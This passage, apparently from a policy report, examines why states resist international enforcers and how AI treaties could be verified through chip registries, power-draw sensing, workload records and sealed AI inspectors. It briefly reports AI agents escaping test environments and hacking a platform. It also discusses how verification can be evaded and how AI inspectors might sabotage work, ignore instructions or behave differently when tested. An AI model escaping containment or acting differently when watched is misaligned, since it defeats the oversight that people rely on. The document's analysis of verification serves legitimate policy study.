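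The example also has only two players, and each can hurt the other. If Varland's victim is small, its refusal to cooperate may not matter to Varland, and larger countries may prefer to leave the response to someone else. Antigua could detect the American breach of trade rules but had little power to punish it. Central enforcement is most useful to countries in this position, but few of them have obtained it from the great powers.

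### Why firmer enforcement can make agreement harder

Patient governments have more reason to keep agreements, but Fearon shows that patience can also prevent them from reaching one. They must first agree on one of many possible deals, and if others will enforce that deal for decades, each government has reason to hold out longer for better terms.

In his model two states can choose between two deals. Both states would prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and talks last until one of them gives in. The expected delay is

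*g* / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*]),

where *g* is the difference between the two deals, *r* is the rate at which governments discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement. If *g* is 1, both costs are 5 and *r* is 10 per cent a year, the expected delay is one year. If the governments are more patient and discount the future by only 5 per cent, it doubles to two years. The better deal is then worth more, and waiting for it costs less.

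Fearon concludes that states may find an international arrangement harder to create the stronger they expect it to be. The result depends on only two deals being possible. In some models where states can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, they agree at once. A government that holds out in talks among many countries also risks exclusion. France and Germany pressured Britain in the 1980s by threatening to form a free trade area without it. Nobody could threaten the Soviet Union or the United States with exclusion in 1947, because a UN force or atomic authority that left out either country would have been an alliance against it.

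Fearon's argument also explains why governments sometimes agree easily. If they do not expect anyone to enforce a deal, its exact terms hardly matter, and they may sign something vague for political reasons. McCloy and Zorin agreed on the principles of a world peace force in one summer, when neither government expected to disarm soon. The UN's founders settled the general wording of Article 43 in 1945, but the talks failed when the permanent members had to say how many aircraft each would supply and where they would be based.

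Bargaining may also explain part of the American attitude to arms control in the 1950s. In a memorandum of June 1955, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, and he did not want to give it up without getting enough in return. Fearon takes the memorandum as evidence that American leaders saw the arms race as a contest they could win by holding out, and that difficulties with inspection were a lesser obstacle.

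### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give inspection much more weight. The usual explanation for the lack of arms control is that governments fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman ask why governments do not simply open their territory to inspection, which can prove their honesty and costs very little compared with weapons.

Their model has two states. One of them may arm in secret. The other can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces, or it can offer concessions in exchange for a promise not to arm. Leaving aside discounting, the promise holds if

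(chance of discovery) × (benefit lost on discovery) ≥ (expected gain from arming) − (cost of arming).

Monitoring may catch a state's attempt to arm before it succeeds, and a successful attempt becomes obvious to everyone. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given year, and monitoring catches half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, the chance of discovery is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent. The more a state could gain by arming, and the faster it could arm, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

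Inspections must also leave the inspected state secure. Inspectors may learn where it keeps its other weapons, how good they are and how to destroy them. If they learn so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack than to honour the deal, the inspected state will foresee this and refuse to let them in.

Suppose Varland has twenty military bases and might hide a banned missile at any one of them. Its neighbour wants a 60 per cent chance of finding the missile, so it asks to visit twelve. Varland believes that after eight visits the neighbour would know enough to bomb Varland's air force on the ground. No number of visits satisfies both governments. If satellites can rule out ten bases, six visits to the other ten are enough, and the two governments can agree.

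In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military use. However tempting it is to cheat, they can make monitoring so thorough that cheating brings no advantage over having no deal. If the model is right, secrecy prevents arms control only because states would endanger themselves by giving it up.

They test the idea on three periods.

- Britain and France between the world wars. Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France's border with Germany at Locarno, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing in the guarantee if they saw what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". Battleships were another matter, since nobody could build one in secret. The naval powers limited them by treaty without any inspection.
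- Iraq after 1991. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. An inspector who learned how Iraq hid documents might also learn how to reach its president. In recordings that American forces later captured, Iraqi leaders discussed this danger. Almost all the sites where Iraq obstructed visits had a connection with the president's security.
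- The superpowers in the 1980s. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The two governments settled on access to fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

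These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence on motives is strong for Britain and for the missile talks. But Coe and Vaynman go beyond the evidence in claiming that war with Iraq would have been avoided without the trade-off. American officials had said that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed, so proof that it had disarmed might not have satisfied them.

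The naval treaties were also less successful than Coe and Vaynman's account suggests. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was a fifth heavier than announced. Foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them. The British Admiralty knew this in 1932 and thought small excesses mattered little.

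*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses. Monitoring has to be closer when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and it reveals more when the technology is spread throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Governments find it hardest to limit technologies with both problems. Aircraft had both in the 1930s, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers.

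Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the early Cold War differs from Fearon's, but the evidence for each is compatible with the other. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would expose more American secrets as well as more Soviet ones. Dulles may have shared this concern and also expected to win the arms race. A government that does not want an agreement can also demand intrusive inspections because it expects its rival to refuse.

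### How well the theories fit the cases

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of other states | The veto; Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan; smaller countries' objections to a UN army | France's acceptance of the High Authority in 1951 |
| Sovereignty costs | The French vote of 1954; the American quarrel with the Appellate Body | EU members' acceptance of fines on themselves |
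| Limits on delegation | The *troika*; consensus appointments at the WTO | Sanctions on Italy, which governments carried out themselves |
| Few deliberate breaches | Late UN dues from poor countries; minor reporting errors | Italy in 1935; North Korea in 1993 |
| Shallow treaties | The IAEA's Statute, which obliged no member to admit inspectors | The missile treaty of 1987 |
| Hard bargaining over terms | The Article 43 talks of 1947 | The failure to revive Article 43 in the 1990s |
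| Transparency-security trade-off | Soviet refusals of inspection; Iran since June 2025 | Article 43; unpaid UN bills; the Appellate Body |

The cases in this table fit Chayes and Chayes's view less well than a random sample of treaties would, because they include unusually many determined violators. Governments planned powerful enforcers mainly for subjects on which they expected deliberate cheating.

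Fear of other states and sovereignty costs are often hard to separate, and both played a part in the French vote of 1954. They are easier to separate in the 1990s, when the permanent members had little reason to fear one another, their old quarrel over bases had lost most of its importance, and a small UN force would have revealed few secrets. The permanent members still signed no Article 43 agreements. They wanted to decide case by case whether to send troops, which fits sovereignty costs and the limits on delegation better than the other explanations in the table.

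With nuclear inspections, by contrast, officials from Gromyko to those in Iran's current government have objected to what inspectors might learn and whom they might tell. A state with many enemies and few weapons has the most to lose from an accurate report, and is often the state others most want to inspect. But even here the trade-off concerns only detection, the first of the five steps of enforcement. It does not explain why the Security Council took no action against North Korea in 2003, after the IAEA had reported the breach.

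The League's sanctions on Italy failed because Britain and France did not want to risk war with Italy. Mearsheimer's account of collective security closely fits their decision, and neither faster detection nor a clearer treaty would have changed it.

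## Proposals for an international AI authority, 2023–2026

In 2023 AI executives and the UN Secretary-General began calling for an international agency, usually one like the IAEA, to oversee the most capable AI models. By December 2026 governments had created two UN bodies for AI, one to study it and one to discuss it, but no agency that could inspect a data centre or penalise a state.

### An "IAEA for AI"

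In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would cover projects above a set level of ability or compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). It would inspect them, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. The following month Guterres said that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

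The authority OpenAI proposed would have taken over detection and judgement, the first two steps of enforcement. It would also have taken over part of the third, because it could have limited a model's release. This would have made it stronger than the IAEA, the agency OpenAI named, which cannot order a country to shut down a reactor. OpenAI's leaders did not explain who would act if a government told a company to ignore the authority, or who would pay.

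In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The governments agreed to keep meeting, and several set up national institutes to test models.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Guterres had appointed an advisory body on AI, which reported in September 2024. The advisers thought states might one day need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew, but they did not propose one yet. They did recommend a scientific panel, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the later UN bodies to that recommendation.

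In August 2025 the General Assembly approved a panel of 40 experts and an annual forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UNB reported that one of the panel's two chairs comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The forum first met in Geneva in July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to the forum, describes the meeting as the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss the subject.

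The panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it can help with detection only by assessing evidence that others have produced or released. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments kept the other four steps. Even so, the United States announced its opposition to all multilateral AI governance the day before the forum's launch in September 2025, according to CSIS.

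### The draft treaty of November 2025

Two months later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so.

The draft treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twenty times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could go ahead under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it at a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would take about four years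 to reach 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds). The treaty would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify.

A new international technical body would track chips and check how their owners used them. It would therefore do much of the work of detecting breaches and supply the evidence for judging them. Member states would decide how to respond, carry out the response and bear the burden of it.

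The draft's strongest penalties are what it calls "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act against the country involved, even if that country had never joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, the member would first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes or an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or use military force against the hardware. Other members would agree to treat such an attack as defensive.

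This arrangement avoids the Security Council veto, much like the 1946 American suggestion to widen the meaning of "armed attack". It also has the weakness that Acheson and Lippmann saw in the Baruch Plan. The United States could bomb a data centre in Varland at little risk to itself, but an attack on one in China might start a nuclear war. The treaty would give both countries a legal basis for acting against smaller states, but they would still have to rely on deterrence against each other.

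Letting each government judge the evidence, as the League did from 1921, carries the further risk that a government wanting to attack a rival could be too quick to find a breach. An attack could also end inspections, as happened in Iran after June 2025. The draft acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

The incidents of that summer made governments more willing to discuss stronger oversight. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published it the next day, by which time 21 countries had signed.

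The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing with independent evaluators before release. They asked governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also called on UN members to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI passed certain capability levels.

Such a body could help with detection and perhaps with judging whether a model had passed a threshold. If a company in Varland trained a model that passed it, the body would convene a meeting, and each government would decide what to do. The call contains no penalties and leaves open whether inspectors could enter a country that objected.

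Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. Russia was not on the Finnish list either, so the call began without any permanent member of the Security Council. The signatories have some influence over companies. The European Union can fine firms that sell there, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The signatories could use this influence without creating a new institution, but doing so would probably start a trade dispute with Washington or Beijing.

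### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency, called a meeting on frontier AI two days after the Finnish publication. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The French government argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibility for peace because it was making dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge easier to obtain.

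Several of the invited speakers asked for more regulation. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for licensing of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with a narrow agreement that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to verify one another's commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards, quick reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His company had gone further in 2023, when it proposed an authority with powers to inspect and restrict.

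ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that worries about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He offered to share the technology's benefits with American allies and partners, and warned that dialogue at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

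China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a role for the UN, but on terms that would protect national control. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and objected to exclusive blocs that forced others to take sides. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and developing countries to have a larger say, Xinhua reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China has promoted. At another Council debate, on 24 November, he opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

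Russia's deputy ambassador told the meeting that each state should set its own controls and that any international dialogue should proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants a single set of global safety standards and promised to put AI at the centre of the G20, a group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives Britain access to the governments missing from the leaders' call, but the group works by consensus and cannot compel its members.

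### The US–China arrangement and the November appeals

The United States and China reached a narrower agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which use different terms for the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" because President Trump dislikes the term "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident or obliges either government to report one.

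The arrangement resembles the telephone and telegraph links that nuclear powers set up for emergencies. It could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network without the company's approval. Each government would still investigate itself and decide what to disclose.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later Guterres gave countries a year to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so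 his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

| Text | Major powers missing | Role for an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, September | All five permanent members, India and Japan | Possibly standards, help with verification and convening states |
| US–China arrangement, September | All other countries | None |
| Paris Call, November | United States and China, as well as Google and Meta | None with authority over states |
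| Guterres's request, November | No state is bound by it | Independent oversight, with its powers still to be settled |

None of these texts gives an international body power to compel a state. The two countries with the most capable AI models have accepted only the arrangement that involves no international body.

### The reasons for refusing in 1946–47 and in 2026

The United States, which had the technological lead both times, proposed an international authority for atomic energy in 1946 and opposed one for AI in 2026. Both policies protected its lead. Baruch's plan would have preserved the American atomic monopoly until the controls were working, and Kratsios offered other countries the benefits of AI but no say over its development.

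Russia's preference for national controls resembles Gromyko's plan of 1946, and it has the same weakness when the offender is a government.

China shares the old Soviet fear of American domination. Fu warned the Council about unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". But the Soviet Union expected to lose votes at the UN, while China can count on considerable support from developing countries. This helps explain why China wants to settle AI rules at the UN. The United States began to worry about the UN's majority in the 1960s and now prefers to deal with China directly.

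One major Soviet objection, that inspectors would expose military secrets, rarely came up in the 2026 debate. At the Council in September, nobody proposed sending inspectors to particular data centres, so no government had to defend its secrets. The objection would probably return once negotiators had to decide which buildings inspectors could enter.

### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

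Supporters of an AI authority often argue from nuclear history. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that states should regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, write that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. One candidate to succeed Guterres has also called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

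The best evidence for these proposals is that governments hostile to each other have accepted some limits on a technology they considered vital. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and most countries have accepted IAEA inspections. Frontier AI also depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make, and regulators could count these chips as they count uranium.

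Critics reply that AI is a commercial product in use almost everywhere, which makes a ban on national programmes much more costly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) names two obstacles to a leading UN role: the rivalry between the United States and China, and private companies' control of most AI capabilities. Private control could make enforcement easier in one respect, since the European Union has been more successful at penalising companies than at penalising governments. But the American threats over Google's fine in 2025 suggest how the United States might react if an international agency tried to delay the release of an American model.

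In 2025 Sophia Hatz, a political scientist in Sweden, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works use that history to discuss the early management of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but finds that the comparison can help researchers understand how rivals behave, learn from plans that failed and see ambitious proposals as worth considering.

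These uses do not depend on an IAEA for AI being a good idea, and the IAEA's history is a reason for caution. Its members took until 1971 to agree on a model for full inspections, whereas Guterres has asked for an AI framework in one year. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, would inspect Varland's data centres but let the United States and China choose which of their own to open to inspectors.

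## Whether AI-based verification removes states' reasons

States have long complained that verification may find breaches too late and may expose secrets unrelated to any breach. Better technology might address both complaints. Governments could use it to check agreements about AI, mostly by checking what computer chips are doing. They could also use AI to check agreements on other subjects, such as nuclear material.

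### Five steps for checking compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of compute are real and follow the rules, and that the state has no large undeclared uses. A verification system is roughly as good as its weakest check, because a government that wanted to cheat would look for that one.

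Suppose Varland joins a treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty described earlier, proposes this limit. Checking whether Varland complies would take five steps.

1. Counting the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these factories could number each chip and enter its buyer in a registry.
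2. Locating them. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 km away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of such servers.
3. Inspecting the data centres. Inspectors compare the chips in the racks with the registry, look for hidden rooms and install tamper-evident cameras. Scher and colleagues expect that they would need continuous access to the chips at first.
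4. Recording the work. The chips, or devices attached to their cables, produce a signed record of each job. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make, so inspectors can tell if someone alters the record later.
5. Re-running samples. Varland saves its model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and repeat the training to see whether they get nearly the same result.

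Inspectors could check a random sample instead of repeating everything. If Varland has falsified one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), whether Varland has a million records or a billion. Sampling works badly against small violations, because if Varland has falsified only one record in 10,000, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

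The re-running could take place in a computer centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while Varland would control the doors and cables so that only the result could leave. In principle, Varland could prove what it had trained without giving anyone a copy of the model.

Baker and colleagues want governments to use more than one method of verification. They describe six layers, each of which could in theory be enough on its own. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, which either copy the data passing between chips or measure things such as electric power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informers,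 though fewer if AI did most of the work.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari rated twenty methods for controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, chips with built-in meters for counting operations might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

| Method | State of development in 2026 |
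|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Location checks by timing signals | Needs engineering; a version that resists tampering needs research |
| Detecting hidden training from electric current | Laboratory prototype on one chip |
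| Signed records of workloads | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Re-running samples of training | Partial methods exist; secure ones need research |
| Tamper-evident record of all data-centre traffic | Design only |

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the prototype in the table. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and trained a program to recognise the pattern of permitted work, without showing it any examples of forbidden training. In a day-long test, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

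This is a very good result for one chip running a small model. If the same false alarm rate held in a data centre with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each, inspectors would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips before accusing anyone. The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the program can miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, and that re-running declared work tightens that limit considerably.

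*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that rival governments may never agree on a machine they both trust. The proposed device would sit on every cable into a data centre and turn each message into a short fingerprint. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints while the operator kept the messages. Months later, the inspectors could pick a fingerprint and demand the original message, and an altered one would not match. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. The designers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The full device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not stop the work.

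Chips with built-in security features are already on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute has used these features in a trial with the company Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But companies designed them mainly for commercial customers, and under a treaty they would have to withstand a government that physically possesses the chips. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's versions of these features. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

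### Missing chips, cheaper AI and weaker codes

All these methods except the human ones work best on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Further work would probably account for many of the rest, but they expect about a million to remain untraced. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not establish where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites it could confirm from public sources, accounted for 15 per cent of the chips.

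Smuggling makes a registry less reliable, because the registered buyer may not be the final user. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. By then, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips for four years. A treaty could do better if the importing governments helped enforce it, but chips smuggled before it took effect would still be missing.

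How much this matters depends on how many chips a violation needs. The times in the table are based on the same chip speed as the earlier calculation for the draft treaty.

| Size of hidden site, in H100 chips | Chance of finding it if nobody disguises it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Fairly high, mainly by satellite | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | Low, because it resembles other commercial buildings | 23 days |
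| 100 | Very low, because it fits in a shipping container | 8 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to disguise a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, inspectors could not rule out its existence. Such a site could break the treaty's limit within days, long before an annual inspection.

AI is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model fell as fast, a violation that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in a year and about 45 in three years. This projection is probably too pessimistic, because the estimate measures the cost of getting answers from a model, not the number of chips needed to train one. But even if the number of chips fell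 only threefold a year, it would fall below 10,000 in just over two years.

One response would be to lower the treaty's limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit. Governments would then be accepting a ban that outsiders could extend to more and more of their industry. They would give up much more sovereignty than under a fixed limit, and would find it harder to foresee how much when signing.

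Signed records depend on cryptography, which AI has begun to weaken. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with human guidance, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption, one of which affects digital signatures. A new treaty would not use such an old method, but Ansari points out a longer-term difficulty. Some chips have their cryptography built into the hardware, and if someone breaks that cryptography, the owner has to replace the chip.

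Rival governments may also learn of a weakness at different times. In a *Joint statement* on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their models had found cryptographic weaknesses, that they had restricted access to these findings and told the US government, and that they saw no immediate threat to the public. Keeping such findings quiet is sensible, but China would have reason to wonder whether the United States could forge the records that a treaty between them relied on.

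### Restricting research as well as chips

Limits on training would not stop researchers from finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. The draft treaty therefore also bans some AI research, but compliance with that ban is much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models each took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

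Scher lists 28 possible measures. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interview researchers almost immediately. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best means of finding secret projects. Other measures would put auditors inside companies, monitor employees' computers or require researchers to register their plans. Tens of thousands of people might have relevant skills, so a government would have to let foreign officials help supervise a whole profession. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression.

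Secret data centres are still the hardest problem on Scher's list. At present a secret project needs both chips and skilled people, either of which might reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will need only the chips.

### AI as an analyst of satellite images and inspection data

AI could help with other treaties by reviewing more evidence than human analysts have time for. Satellites photograph far more of the earth than people can examine closely, and inspectors collect camera footage, seal records and government declarations. The IAEA already searches scientific publications for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Software could read many more of these publications, in more languages, and compare them with trade records and photographs.

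The result still depends on whether the evidence contains a sign of the breach. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those using more than 10 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

False alarms are a problem when violations are rare. Suppose Varland has a million commercial buildings and ten of them contain banned equipment. A program that classifies 99 per cent of buildings correctly would probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. If a second, independent source such as electricity records were equally accurate, checking the flagged buildings against it would reduce the false alarms to about 100, few enough for inspectors to visit. AI makes such comparisons easier, but Varland would have to hand over its electricity records first.

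Nuclear accounting has a similar limit. No program could find a theft of 8 kg in the yearly plutonium balance of the reprocessing plant discussed earlier, because the measurement error is ten times as large. But a program might detect that a camera recorded an unscheduled container movement on the day a seal failed, which a tired analyst could overlook. This could shorten the time between a breach and its discovery at declared plants. It would help less at undeclared plants, where the IAEA has no cameras.

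### An inspector that reports only a verdict

A more ambitious idea is to let an AI model examine a country's secrets and tell the outside world only whether it found a breach. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. In one business example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, but the company does not want to show its code. They agree on a model, the exact question, the material it will examine and the permitted answers, YES and NO. The model reads the code, answers, and then loses all memory of what it read.

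Cryptographic methods can already answer simple, well-defined questions, such as which of two people is richer, without revealing the private information behind the answer. They become impractically slow for a question like "Does this factory have a military purpose?", which has no exact mathematical form. A language model can work with such a question, but nobody can prove that its answer is right.

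The model must keep nothing from one inspection to the next, information must leave only by the agreed route, and the model must be both competent and honest. In 2025 Shumailov and colleagues considered all three conditions only partly achievable. The Google model they tested judged only 35 per cent of answers to a puzzle about colouring networks correctly, but models have improved greatly since then, so competence is now less of an obstacle.

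Such an inspector could ease the trade-off between transparency and security. In the earlier example, a machine could examine all twenty of Varland's bases and report only whether any held a banned missile. The neighbour would get a better search than it had asked for and learn nothing that helped it bomb Varland's air force. The sensor that the superpowers accepted at a missile factory in the 1980s was a primitive version of this.

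The treaty would have to limit the number of questions as well as the answers, because a neighbour that could ask questions without limit would soon locate the air force. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one location among a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Someone also has to build the AI inspector, and the United States and China have the strongest models. Neither would readily let the other's model read its military files, especially after American intelligence used UN inspectors' equipment to spy on Iraq. A neutral country could host the machine, but it would still need chips and software from somewhere. Shumailov and colleagues found no established standard for who should run such a system. They imagine X-raying the hardware to compare it with its blueprints and enclosing it in metal to block radio signals. If the model is public, both sides can study it,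 but a government could also use that access to find ways to fool it.

Testing the model beforehand would help only partly. Discussing a similar proposal for AI to review companies' code, Scher notes that inspectors would need to know that the system was not sabotaging the work and that nobody could persuade it to ignore its instructions. Scher also notes that AI models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a model might behave well in tests but differently when inspecting a missile base.

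Each side could instead run its own model on the same files inside a sealed room. If both models answered NO, both governments could be fairly confident that there was no breach. If the American model found a breach and the Chinese one did not, people would have to look at the evidence to settle the matter. They would also have to look at it if Varland disputed a YES from a single inspector. A verdict without evidence is much like an accusation based on secret intelligence, and other governments may not risk a war or a trade embargo because of it.

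### Which reasons would remain

Faster detection could make some agreements possible without a central enforcer, as in the earlier example of two equally strong countries. AI might make detection fast enough when a breach develops slowly, such as building an enrichment plant. It would help less with a training run that takes 2.3 days, or with any breach that leaves the cheater strong enough to ignore the response.

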